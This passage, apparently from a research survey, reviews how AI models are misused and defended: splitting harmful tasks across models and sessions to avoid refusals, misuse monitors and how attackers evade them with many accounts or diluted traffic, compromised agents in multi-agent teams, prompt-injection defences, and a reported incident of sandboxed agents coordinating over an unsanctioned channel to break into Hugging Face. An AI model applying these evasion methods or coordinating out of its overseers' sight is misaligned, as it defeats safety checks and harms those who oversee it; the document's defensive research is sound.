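These models are now old, but the method still works on newer ones. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier tests used questions that were too easy or that models would answer without being tricked. From 4,800 generated questions, they kept the roughly 1% that strong models could answer, safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. On the 50 biology questions they kept, GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked directly. A weak model that split each question, sent the pieces to GPT-5 and combined the answers scored 45%, or 51% after extra training. The difference overstates the attacker's gain, because the questions were multiple-choice and refusals counted as errors, which put GPT-5's direct score below what guessing would achieve.

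Splitting helped most against models that often refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 65% when asked directly, and splitting raised this to 82%, less than the 89% that the best jailbreaks achieved. On questions that models don't refuse, splitting lowered accuracy. The benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding refusals rather than from the extra computation.

The members of the attacker's team can also be copies of one model. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful tasks, each divided into steps. They counted an attempt as successful if it produced half of the required components, a lenient standard. The average success rate was 18.7% when one request contained all the steps, 26% when the steps came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each step went to a fresh session. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not meaningfully easier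 to misuse this way.

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one weak model to split 600 harmful goals into five harmless-looking questions each and to combine the answers. They varied only the model that answered the questions. In two model families, judges generally found the combined result more useful for the harmful goal when a larger model answered. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the questions outright. It partly refused another 19%, but a partial refusal can still contain something the attacker needs.

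Liao and colleagues also prove a bound. Let Δ be a model's excess loss, which measures how far its answers to the allowed questions differ from those implied by its training data. If the attacker asks k questions, the chance of a harmful combined result differs from the corresponding chance under the training data by at most

√(kΔ/2).

A better model has a smaller Δ, so it comes closer to supplying the pieces if its training data already contain them. With five questions, the bound is informative (below 1) only if Δ is less than 0.4 in natural-logarithm units. Excess loss adds up over every word of an answer, so Δ may well exceed this limit for long answers, which makes the experiment stronger evidence than the theorem.

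### Counting the combinations

With 20 available models, an attacker can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A 21st model adds 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. If one of the original 20 starts refusing instead, the other 19 can still form 171 pairs and 969 groups of three. A defender who tests combinations one by one, or trains a detector on the output of known ones, would struggle to keep up.

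But most of these combinations may be useless to the attacker. Of the 15 pairs that Jones and colleagues tested, only six beat their better member by more than 15 points. The other nine gained 10 points at most, and two of them did slightly worse than one member alone. A useful pair needs a capable model and a willing one that is good enough to finish the job. If four of the 20 models are capable and three others are willing and good enough, only 12 of the 190 pairs would be useful. A defender could narrow the search to these 12 by testing each of the 20 models for capability and willingness.

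The same structure makes members easy to replace. All six successful pairs contained either Llama 2 70B or Mistral 7B, and each of these worked with every Claude model. If Opus had become unavailable, an attacker using Llama 2 70B could have switched to Sonnet or Haiku and lost less than 4 points.

Testing with only one weak model can also mislead a developer. A developer who tested Opus only with Llama 2 13B would have found a success rate of 4%, about a tenth of the rate with the 70B version. Testing only with the largest weak model isn't safe either, since Llama 2 7B did better than 13B with every Claude model, and Mistral 7B did better than the larger Mixtral. The developer has to try many weak models and repeat the test as new ones appear, which Jones and colleagues recommend doing for as long as a model is in use.

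### Watching the task or the account

The supplier of a commercial model normally sees only the requests sent to its own service. It can look for signs of a harmful task in those requests, whichever other models the attacker uses. How well this works depends on how much of the task the supplier can see.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 transcripts that showed the whole interaction. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The monitors were much worse at recognising when the harm began. All of them did poorly at raising an alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task, typically a window of ten messages. Timing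 matters because an alarm after the last step cannot bring back stolen data.

If the attacker uses a new session for each piece of a split task, the supplier needs a record for each user. Brown and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a model that classifies single prompts, reached an AUC of only 0.60 on such pieces. They built a system that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and judges them together, which raised the AUC of a larger model from 0.71 to 0.86. An attacker who mixed in many harmless requests could still raise the false positive rate.

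Isak and Dressman propose Magnet, a defence that keeps a checklist for each user. Experts list the components that a known type of attack requires, and a language model ticks off those that the user's sessions have produced. Ticks are permanent, so harmless sessions cannot dilute the record. In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75% of attacks, compared with 45% for a detector that judged each session separately. The reported scores imply that about 95% of Magnet's alarms were correct.

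Honest users can also accumulate ticks on the checklist. Suppose an attack needs four components that all have innocent uses, and each session of a busy web developer has a 1% chance of producing each one. After 200 sessions, the developer has produced all four with probability (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)⁴, or 56%. The harmless cases in the test came from general conversations and failed attacks, so the test may not have covered users like this. The checklist also misses any attack that the experts did not list.

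### When the requests come from many accounts

Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses one account. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They call a party that can pool all the answers it receives, however many accounts it uses, an access coalition. Three strangers who each ask one innocent question can produce exactly the same traffic as one attacker who asks all three from separate accounts, so no analysis of that traffic alone can tell the two cases apart.

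Liao and colleagues trained a small model to find earlier questions that serve the same hidden goal, even when the wording and topic differ. This helps a supplier to group requests by purpose, but a shared purpose does not prove that one person has collected all the answers.

Sun and colleagues calculate what protection then costs. Say an attack needs three pieces of code, and for each piece the service receives one request from the attacker and ten from honest users. The cheapest certain defence is to choose one piece and refuse everyone who asks for it, which turns away ten honest requests. If the service can afford to refuse only B honest requests on average, it can do this only some of the time, and the attacker's chance of success is at least

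1 − B/10.

A 1% limit on false refusals allows B = 0.3 false refusals across 30 honest requests, so the attacker succeeds at least 97% of the time. If everyone may try up to five times, the service has to refuse all five of a user's attempts to stop them, and the attacker's minimum success rate rises to 99.4%.

The service does much better if it recognises the accounts of honest users and the attacker's accounts are new. In one such setup, refusing about 0.8% of honest requests was enough to stop every attack on the first attempt. But with a 1% limit on refusals, the attacker succeeded 37% of the time when allowed two attempts and 92% when allowed sixteen.

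Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of other traffic. On the main test set, the best policy within these limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. A reference system that knew who received each answer stopped every attack and refused no honest requests. In a separate simulation, an attacker that adapted using only the knowledge of which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that did not adapt.

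These results depend on the attacker's requests looking like honest ones. The experiment ensured this by rotating the attacker's role among matching requests, which removed clues that real traffic might contain. Protection also harms honest users less when few of them want the same pieces. With one honest request for each of the attacker's, one policy cut the attacker's success rate to 40% on types of task new to the policy, but the rate rose back to 84% when the attacker had five attempts.

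Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities reliably, making new ones harder to obtain, or controlling how people can use the answers. The first two make it harder to leave and rejoin a pool of agents, but they don't affect work the attacker does on its own computer or let one supplier see requests sent to another. Isak and Dressman expect attacks to succeed more often if the attacker sends each piece of a task to the model least likely to refuse it, though they did not test this.

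Defenders can avoid these gaps by checking the result at the point where the attacker uses it. The software company's reviewers, for example, can look for flaws in a submitted program regardless of which models wrote it or how many accounts the attacker used. But this cannot help when the attacker wants information for private use.

### Coalitions that grow

In all these studies, one person or program holds the attacker's team together. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a looser arrangement, in which the effective attacker is an "expanding coalition" of agents. Its members recruit other agents by attacking them or by getting them to adopt the coalition's goals. Security analysts usually assume the worst case, in which a single adversary controls every compromised machine. A growing coalition may be just as well coordinated, but its size changes during the attack.

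A fixed corruption budget does not describe such an attacker well. In a pool of 100 agents, a designer might assume that at most ten are compromised, well under a third. If every compromised agent, including each new recruit, wins over one honest agent a day, there are 20 after one day and 40 after two. If the operator also restores half of the compromised agents at the end of each day, the number returns to ten each time. The budget therefore has to account for how fast compromised agents win over others and how fast the operator can restore them.

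Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use the coalition to describe threats, and do not measure how fast coalitions grow. They add that a coalition's goals may come from a person, the agents' training or both, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible and where to intervene. For attacks that combine different models, they recommend keeping records of what each agent contributed and setting policies that apply across agents. An operator can impose these measures on its own agents, but not on a team that the attacker runs elsewhere.

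Agents can also form a group when their operator believes they are isolated. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a report on the incident in August with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written by one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel. METR reported more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents taking part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. All of the agents were OpenAI's, so the incident is weak evidence about outsiders who combine models from several suppliers. But a safety assessment that treated each agent as working alone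 would have missed a group with hundreds of members.

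## Guarantees that hold for any small enough set of compromised agents

Most of the attackers so far gained something by choosing well, whether a route, a group or the moment to switch agents. A defender can reply with a proof that the choice makes no difference. Such a guarantee has this form:

for every set C of at most f compromised agents, and whatever those agents do, the team's output is acceptable.

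The proof covers any set of f compromised agents, so it holds even if an attacker studies the team for a month before choosing them.

The guarantee must still hold after the committee has been drawn at random. The random committee of seven failed this requirement once the attacker knew its members, but a committee of 21 met it against an attacker who could compromise ten agents.

The proof also assumes a given number of agents, a given level of performance from the honest ones, a given set of links and, usually, that C stays the same throughout the run. If a change in the grouping alters any of these, the proof no longer applies to the team.

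### SecMAS and the most consistent answer

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) offer such a guarantee for language-model agents in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*. Their method, SecMAS, is a rule for combining answers.

1. A manager agent gives a subtask to a group of m agents with the same role, and each answers independently.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two answers is 1 if their lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
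3. For each answer, the rule adds up its similarities to the m − f − 2 other answers most like it, its neighbours.
4. The manager adopts the answer with the highest total.

With ten agents and f = 2, each answer has six neighbours and leaves out three others. At most two of those three are malicious, so at least one is honest. An honest answer is therefore at least as similar to each of its neighbours as to an honest answer it leaves out, which keeps its total high. At most one of a malicious answer's neighbours is also malicious, so it must resemble at least five honest answers to win. The rule adapts one that Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017 for combining gradients in distributed training.

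The theorem assumes that honest answers lie close to the correct one. If every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε with the correct answer, then the chosen answer, honest or malicious, has a similarity above

1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

The premise holds with probability greater than 1 − m × exp(−ε²/2σ²), where σ describes how widely honest answers scatter. For ten agents and f = 2, C² is about 10.2. If ε is 0.02, the chosen answer has a similarity of at least 0.80 to the correct one. Raising f to 4 protects against more attackers but increases C² to 25, which lowers the guaranteed similarity to 0.50.

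A second theorem limits how similar the chosen answer can be to the attacker's target. If the target has a similarity of 0.3 with the correct answer, and ε is again 0.02 with f = 2, the chosen answer's similarity to the target stays below 0.85. The theorem as stated lacks a necessary exception for targets close to the correct answer. Under the first theorem, any answer whose similarity to the correct answer is above 0.80 can win, so a target that close could itself be chosen.

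### How SecMAS did in tests

Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and their solutions, and Claude Opus 5 checked the solutions. Each system had a manager and four groups of ten agents, running a mixture of six models. Two of the ten agents in one randomly chosen group were malicious.

The attacker tested its attacks on its own copy of the system. In each of up to 15 rounds, one model proposed malicious answers, a stand-in manager combined them with honest ones, and a third model scored the result and suggested improvements. When the attacker knew the honest answers, the rule and the manager's model, these attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against the five other rules tested. No attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against SecMAS, even when the attacker had tailored its answers to that rule.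 SecMAS caused no measurable loss of quality when there was no attack, and it remained effective when three of the ten agents were malicious.

It became vulnerable when the experimenters set f to 1 and left two malicious agents in the group. Each answer then leaves out only two others, both of which could be malicious, so the first step of the proof fails. Wang and colleagues suggest setting f to m/2 − 1, or 4 in a group of ten, when the number of malicious agents is unknown. This setting hardly affected quality in their tests.

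The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Without an attack, the systems' final solutions had an average similarity of about 0.78 with the correct ones. If answers to subtasks vary about as much, ε must be at least 0.22, and the theorem's lower bound on similarity falls below −1, a bound that every possible answer meets.

A short calculation shows where an attacker might still get through. Suppose the eight honest answers all have similarity h with one another, and the two malicious agents submit identical text with similarity s to each honest answer. If s is no higher than h, an honest answer scores 6h and a malicious one scores 1 + 5s. The attacker wins if

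s > (6h − 1)/5.

The attacker needs s above 0.952 when honest answers are very alike (h = 0.96), but only above 0.64 when they vary more (h = 0.70). Wang and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks may succeed where the quality of honest answers varies a lot.

Even the strict case may be easy for an attacker who wants to hide a flaw in a program. The attacker could take a correct program, change one line and submit it from both agents. The flawed program's embedding might barely differ from the original's, so the flawed program would win. The tests did not cover this, because the attacker's solutions differed substantially from the correct ones. SecMAS also doesn't protect against mistakes that honest agents share, for the same reason that voting among similar models doesn't.

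### Dividing a safe team into unsafe ones

Suppose the software company has twelve interchangeable agents, three of them compromised. If all twelve work on the same subtask, the honest agents outnumber the compromised ones nine to three. The company then randomly divides the twelve agents into four teams of three, each with a different subtask.

The three compromised agents can occupy the twelve places in C(12,3) = 220 ways. They are in three different teams in 4 × 3³ = 108 of these. In the other 112, at least two of them share a team and hold a majority there. A random division therefore gives the attacker a majority in some team with probability 112/220, or about 51%, although no more agents have been compromised. An attacker that can choose its agents' places, by rejoining or by waiting for the division before compromising anyone, can get a majority in a team every time.

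The table compares other ways of dividing the same twelve agents. SecMAS needs m to be at least 2f + 2, so it can't tolerate any compromised agents in a team of three. With f = 1, each answer would have no neighbours and every total would be zero.

| Division | Most compromised agents a team can have and keep an honest majority | Most that SecMAS allows | Chance that a random division leaves some team without an honest majority |
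|---|---|---|---|
| One team of 12 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Two teams of 6 | 2 | 2 | 18% |
| Three teams of 4 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| Four teams of 3 | 1 | 0 | 51% |

Redrawing the teams for every job increases the risk if a single bad team is enough to do harm. With four teams of three, the chance that at least one of five jobs has a bad team is 97%. The cuckoo rule wouldn't help either, because it keeps honest majorities only in groups large enough that compromised agents are unlikely to outnumber honest ones by chance.

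To withstand three compromised agents, whichever teams they are on, each team needs at least seven members for an honest majority and eight for SecMAS. Twelve agents are enough for only one such team. The company could instead have all twelve agents answer all four subtasks, but it would then pay for 48 answers rather than 12.

The same problem affects limits set for a whole system. The tests of SecMAS used 40 agents in four groups. Five compromised agents are 12.5% of the 40, but if all five are in one group, they make up half of it, and no setting of f covers that. The company also has to recalculate f when membership changes. If two honest agents leave a group of ten with four compromised members, the remaining eight are evenly split, and the earlier setting of f = 4 no longer guarantees anything.

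### Reaching agreement over a network

SecMAS relies on a manager that sees every answer. Robot and sensor researchers have studied teams without a manager, in which each agent receives messages only from its neighbours. Typically, each agent holds a number, such as a heading or an estimate, and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' numbers. A single compromised agent that never changes its number can then pull every other agent's number towards its own until they match.

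A method called W-MSR makes averaging safer. An agent sorts its neighbours' numbers, discards up to F that are higher than its own and up to F that are lower, starting with the most extreme, and averages the rest with its own. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) points out that the agent needs no map of the network and does not have to identify the compromised neighbours.

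Discarding numbers can also stop honest agents from agreeing. Suppose there are eight agents, none of them compromised, in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to the other three in its group and to exactly one agent in the other group. One group starts at 0, the other at 1, and F is 1. Each agent at 0 receives three 0s and a single 1, which it discards. The agents at 1 likewise discard the single 0 they receive, so every agent keeps its starting number and the two groups never agree.

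A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. That agent hears too much from outside to discard it all. In the example, each agent has one outside neighbour, so the graph is only 1-robust. If all eight agents were linked to one another, it would be 4-robust, because the smaller of any two groups has at most four members, so each member has at least four neighbours outside the group.

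According to *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the required robustness depends on whether the limit on compromised agents applies to each agent's neighbours or to the whole network. If each agent may have up to F compromised neighbours, a fixed graph is sufficient if it is (2F + 1)-robust and can fail if it is not at least (F + 1)-robust. If the whole network has at most F compromised agents, honest agents agree if and only if the graph is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. For F = 1, this means that for any two groups with no members in common, either every member of at least one group has two or more neighbours outside that group, or at least two agents across both groups have two or more neighbours outside their own group.

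In each case, the honest agents settle on a number between their lowest and highest starting values. If their risk scores for a program range from 2 to 4, the attacker cannot push the result to 9, but it may still influence which number between 2 and 4 they settle on.

The number of links is a poor guide to robustness. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) summarises older results that require the compromised agents to be fewer than a third of the total and fewer than half the network's connectivity, which is the number of agents that must be removed to split it. The eight-agent example has a connectivity of four, so it meets both conditions for one compromised agent. A more demanding protocol could work there, but W-MSR does not. A fully connected team would lose W-MSR's guarantee if a planner reorganised it into two halves and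 gave each agent one contact in the other half, even if no agents were added or newly compromised.

### When the links keep changing

The simplest way to extend these guarantees to moving teams is to require enough robustness at every moment, as *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) does with (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness. This is hard to check because the definition covers every pair of non-overlapping groups, and twenty agents have about 1.7 billion such pairs. The robots therefore rely on a condition that is easier to check, a minimum number of neighbours for each honest agent. This condition is sufficient but may require more links than necessary.

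Two other approaches allow some gaps. *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* (2013) assumes that compromised agents make up no more than a set fraction of each agent's neighbours, and proves agreement on changing networks if each arrangement is robust enough and lasts for a minimum time. Other work combines all the links that appear within a time window and requires only the combined graph to be robust. Both conditions limit how fast an operator may reorganise the team.

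In *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs*, Lee and Panagou (2025) ask what can still be guaranteed when the network as a whole is not robust enough. In their setting, leaders send out a reference value that the followers should adopt. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) considers the same setting but requires that, at every moment, every group of followers include an agent with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside the group. Lee and Panagou drop this requirement and protect whichever followers have enough connections.

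At each step, the algorithm first determines which agents can safely take part. The leaders start as active. A follower becomes active once at least 2F + 1 of its neighbours are active, so activation spreads from agent to agent. Active followers then update their values using W-MSR, while inactive followers keep their old values and send nothing.

For F = 1, a follower needs three active neighbours to become active. Suppose the coder hears three leaders, the reviewer hears two leaders and the coder, and the tester hears one leader and the reviewer. The coder becomes active first, then the reviewer. The tester has only two active neighbours, so it waits. If later link changes give it a third again and again, it will also converge to the leaders' value. The theorem guarantees this for every honest follower that is active infinitely often, on any sequence of graphs, once the leaders' value has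 stopped changing.

An attacker can still decide which agents get left out. If the coder is compromised and reports itself inactive, the reviewer has only two active neighbours and never takes part. The guarantee prevents the reviewer from adopting a false value but does not ensure that it learns the true one.

Lee and Panagou's guarantee holds however the links E change, provided that the members V and the set C of compromised agents stay fixed and no honest agent ever has more than F compromised neighbours. It also concerns numbers, which can be ordered, so the software team could use it to agree on a risk score but not on a program. These works prove and simulate results for robots and similar systems, but nobody has tested whether language-model agents would follow such a protocol faithfully.

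### Limits that need no count of attackers

All these guarantees fail if the company underestimates the number of compromised agents. Least privilege avoids that risk by giving each agent only the permissions its job requires. If the web reader has no access to customer records, an attacker who controls it can't use it to read them, whether or not the attacker also controls another agent. But compromised agents can combine their permissions, as in Spera's example, so the company has to review the combined permissions each time a member joins or a link appears.

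Isolated memory limits what one agent can pass to another. Everything an ordinary agent reads stays in its context and can influence every later decision. *AgentSys* (Wen, Li and colleagues) measured the effect on undefended agents doing tasks with four tool calls. An injected instruction succeeded 61% of the time if the agent read it after the first call, 15% after the second and 6% after the third.

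*AgentSys* keeps outside text away from the main agent.

1. Before using a tool, the main agent declares which fields it wants back, for example a name and an email address.
2. A short-lived worker reads the tool's raw output and fills in the fields. It sees neither the main agent's memory nor the user's request.
3. The main agent accepts the result only if ordinary program code can parse it as structured data. It never sees the raw text.
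4. If the worker wants to do something with outside effects, such as sending a message, a validator compares the action with the user's request and the list of earlier calls. The validator doesn't see the raw text either.
5. If the validator refuses, another model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the text, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed limit.

The table gives results on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model. CaMeL here is a defence that applies stricter rules about how data may flow, not the agent framework with nearly the same name. IsolateGPT runs each application in its own sandbox.

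| Design | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Validator and text cleaning, no isolation | 8.6% | 62.5% |
| Isolation alone | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| AgentSys in full | 0.8% | 64.4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% |
| IsolateGPT | 0% | 6.3% |

Isolation alone stopped about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The validator and the cleaning step mainly helped the agent finish its tasks. The full system used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent (3.25 million compared with 0.82 million).

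Attackers who knew the design did somewhat better. The handwritten attack, which asked the worker to add an extra field to its result, succeeded 1.4% of the time. Automated rewriting of the attack raised the success rate to 2.1% overall and 6.9% on banking tasks. The check in step 3 confirms only that the result is structured data, so an undeclared field can pass. The company could reject such fields with a few lines of code, but it can't block every instruction sent this way, because a field that holds a name can also hold an instruction.

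These rates come from one small model and a modest search, and the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* might raise them. Isolation still has an advantage over voting when the grouping changes. It applies to each worker separately, so adding, removing or compromising other workers doesn't weaken it. The main agent is the exception, since it makes all the decisions and nothing in the design limits what it could do if compromised.

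### When worst-case defence costs too much

A guarantee against the worst attacker can be wasteful if the real one is weaker or wants something else. Collins and Brown (2020), in *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games*, calculated this loss in a simple model. Agents choose between two conventions, x and y, and benefit when they match their neighbours. Matching on x gives each agent a payoff of 1 + α per link, matching on y gives 1, and choosing y also reduces an agent's payoff by p. The attacker attaches k impostors that always play y. One kind of attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. The other, an "advertiser", wants as many agents as possible to choose y.

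The operator has to choose the network without knowing which kind it will face. With 200 agents, 100 links, α = 0.9, p = 0.6 and 160 impostors, the operator could divide the agents into 100 linked pairs, or put all the links into one dense block of 15 agents and leave the other 185 isolated. The paper's formulas give the following total payoffs for the agents.

| Network | Attacker wants maximum harm | Attacker wants the most converts |
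|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs | 221 | 221 |
| One dense block | 154 | 284 |

An attacker who wants to cause harm uses 99 impostors to take over the block, which contains all the valuable links. An advertiser ignores the block because it can convert an isolated agent with a single impostor. Pairs are safer, but by choosing them the operator gives up 63 units if the attacker is an advertiser. The operator should choose the block only if it is at least 51% sure that the attacker is an advertiser.

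With fewer than 151 impostors, the choice matters much less, because the operator can link 101 agents in a line that neither kind of attacker can take over. Collins and Brown prove that for weak attackers in general, the relative loss from planning for the worst shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, where m is the number of links, but for moderately strong attackers, planning for the worst is far from optimal.

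Their agents are players in a game, not language models, but the AgentDojo results involve a similar choice. CaMeL stopped every attack in a test that used only the standard attack. AgentSys let through 2.1% of attacks in its strongest adaptive test but completed 34 more tasks out of every 100 than CaMeL. If one task in 100 comes under attack, CaMeL is the better choice only if a successful attack does more harm than about 1,700 completed tasks are worth. If every task comes under attack, the threshold falls to about ten tasks. The software company might therefore use CaMeL for jobs that touch customer records, where one leak could do more harm than years of unfinished tasks, and AgentSys for the rest.

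## Training and testing against attackers and teams that change

A worst-case guarantee requires assuming a limit on what the attacker can do, and the company may not know what limit to choose. It could instead train its agents against attackers and hope that what they learn also works against new ones. If it trains them against only one attacker, they may learn little beyond how to beat that one.

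Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, explain this with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary pushes it with wind. Suppose leaning into the wind earns 10, leaning the wrong way earns 0, and walking carefully earns 7 in any wind (these scores are invented). If the wind in training always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and scores 0 when the wind comes from the south. If half the adversaries blow from each side, leaning either way earns 5 on average, so the robot learns to walk carefully.

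The method trains the agent alongside several adversaries, picking one at random for each practice run. Each adversary receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed and learns only from its own runs. The method doesn't force the adversaries to differ, but they start from different random settings, and an agent that becomes too specialised against one leaves weaknesses that another can exploit.

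Vinitsky and colleagues then swapped adversaries between separate training runs. Agents trained against a single adversary scored well against their own but very badly against the others, while agents trained against three held up against adversaries they had not trained against. A developer looking only at scores from the end of training would have missed this difference.

The table gives average rewards for three simulated robots after changes in friction that none of them had practised.

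| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training with a population of adversaries helped a great deal on Hopper but hardly at all on Ant. Hopper's score peaked at three adversaries and generally declined as more were added, perhaps because the total amount of training stayed the same and each adversary got less of it.

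The combat units that trained against single-target attackers and then lost to Wolfpack had the same problem. A code reviewer could develop it too if its only training opponent always hid flaws in database code.

### Working out which teammate is compromised

An attacker may also control a member of the team. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) give each agent a hidden type, honest or compromised, at the start of a run. Each agent uses what it has seen to estimate how likely each teammate is to be compromised, and acts on that estimate. Earlier methods made agents equally suspicious of every teammate throughout the run, and so too wary of honest ones.

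Suppose the coder knows that exactly one of its four colleagues is compromised, so it starts at 25% for each. A compromised agent makes an odd request in 60% of rounds and an honest one in 20%. In the first round, only the web reader makes one. That is three times as likely if the web reader is compromised (0.6/0.2), while a round without an odd request is half as likely from a compromised agent (0.4/0.8). By Bayes' rule, the coder's suspicion of the web reader rises to

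3 / (3 + 3 × 0.5) = 67%.

After two more rounds like this, it reaches 92% and then 99%.

Real agents don't know these probabilities, so Li and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate them, using the true types as labels. They tested the method on a simple matrix game, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft II battle in which one of four units turned against the others. Under the strongest attack, the method did about as well as a version that received the true types. Averaged over several kinds of attack and malfunction, it beat the existing methods by 25% in StarCraft and by about 6% in the other two games.

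Li and colleagues also prove that, as a run gets longer, agents with beliefs do at least as well as agents without them, because the beliefs converge on the truth. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot switch agents during a run. If the attacker releases the web reader after three rounds and takes over the reviewer, the coder's suspicion of the web reader is still 96% one round after the switch and 85% after two. The coder doesn't suspect both equally until three rounds after the switch. If the attacker had waited 30 rounds before switching, the coder would have needed another 30 to suspect both equally.

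The coder could avoid becoming too certain by allowing for a small chance of a switch in every round. Li and colleagues consider attackers that control several agents, or act only some of the time, straightforward extensions, but their experiments used one attacker, fixed for the whole run.

### Retraining against an attacker who also retrains

An attacker can train against the finished team as well. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) does this in pursuit games where the attacking team sees only some of its opponents. The attack learns a separate policy for each number of visible opponents and switches between them as that number changes. It therefore adapts to an opposing team that seems to change but actually stays the same.

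Ma and colleagues tried three defences. Retraining the victims against the attack for five rounds did not make them safe, probably because it moved their weaknesses instead of removing them. Fine-tuning them during use had a limited effect. The third defence was a policy ensemble, in which the victims choose from a set of trained policies. When the attacker could practise against the whole set, the ensemble changed the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3% in every setting. When the attacker could practise against only a third of the set, effectiveness fell by about 13% on average over 30 settings, but results ranged from a 43% fall to a 10% rise.

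They recommend updating the set regularly and making its policies more diverse. But training time favours the attacker. In one of the games, training the victims with a standard method took 32 hours on average and training the attack took 46 minutes, so an attacker could prepare about 40 attacks while the defender trained one replacement. However, the attacker needs many practice games against the victims, which a defender may be able to restrict.

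### Attackers and defenders that learn together

In *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), attackers and a team of language-model agents train at the same time.

1. The attackers first learn from about 4,000 examples based on known jailbreaks, so that their early attempts are not trivial.
2. They then rewrite harmful prompts while the defenders solve mathematics problems and try to resist.
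3. Attackers earn a reward when the team's final output is harmful. Defenders earn theirs for safe replies, a safe final output and correct answers.
4. The training program compares each agent's reward with the average on its own side, which makes learning more stable.

Pan and colleagues tested teams of three agents in chain, tree and fully connected topologies. For their larger model, the attack success rate averaged 26% without a defence and 3.7% after the joint training, across all 21 combinations of attack, task and topology. A separate inspector agent that read all messages lowered the rate to 6.6%, which means much of the protection did not require training.

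They also compared training against learning attackers with training against a fixed pool of attack prompts. Training against learning attackers reduced the attack success rate by 12% in the NetSafe test, where one agent has a malicious personality. The gain was marginal in the two tests where the attack altered messages between agents or the user's instructions. Those tests draw on 300 prompts from existing jailbreak collections, which a fixed training pool may already prepare defenders for well.

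The three test attacks did not learn from the defenders' responses. Swapping in newly trained attackers, much as Vinitsky and colleagues did, would reveal more about whether the defenders had overfitted to their training partners.

Agents can also behave unsafely during a job even when the final output is safe. In the fully connected team, attacks on messages reached the final output on 3% of mathematics problems, but 45% of the agents behaved unsafely at some point. In the software team, an agent that behaved unsafely might already have sent out customer records.

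### Teamwork with strangers

When the planner adds a database specialist, the coder has to cooperate with an agent it has not worked with before. Researchers call cooperation with unfamiliar partners, without an agreement in advance, ad hoc teamwork. A common approach is to keep a list of possible partner types, infer a partner's type from its behaviour and adapt to it. The Bayesian method of Li and colleagues is similar, except that one of the types is hostile.

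Most work on ad hoc teamwork leaves out saboteurs. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the three standard assumptions as no prior coordination, no control over teammates, and collaborative teammates. *ROTATE* (2025), which generates training partners automatically, excludes saboteurs for a practical reason. If a partner ruins every outcome, the learner gets a low reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing about how to cooperate. *ROTATE* therefore limits how badly its training partners can behave, and assumes that the partners in its tests act in good faith.

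*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) describes training an agent for the worst mix of partners, which is closer to training against an attacker. Suppose one policy scores 10 with careful partners and 2 with hasty ones, while another scores 6 with both. The first is better if most partners are careful, but the second is better in the worst case. Training for the worst case could help against an attacker who influences which partners an agent gets, but it would not prepare the agent for sabotage unless the mix included saboteurs.

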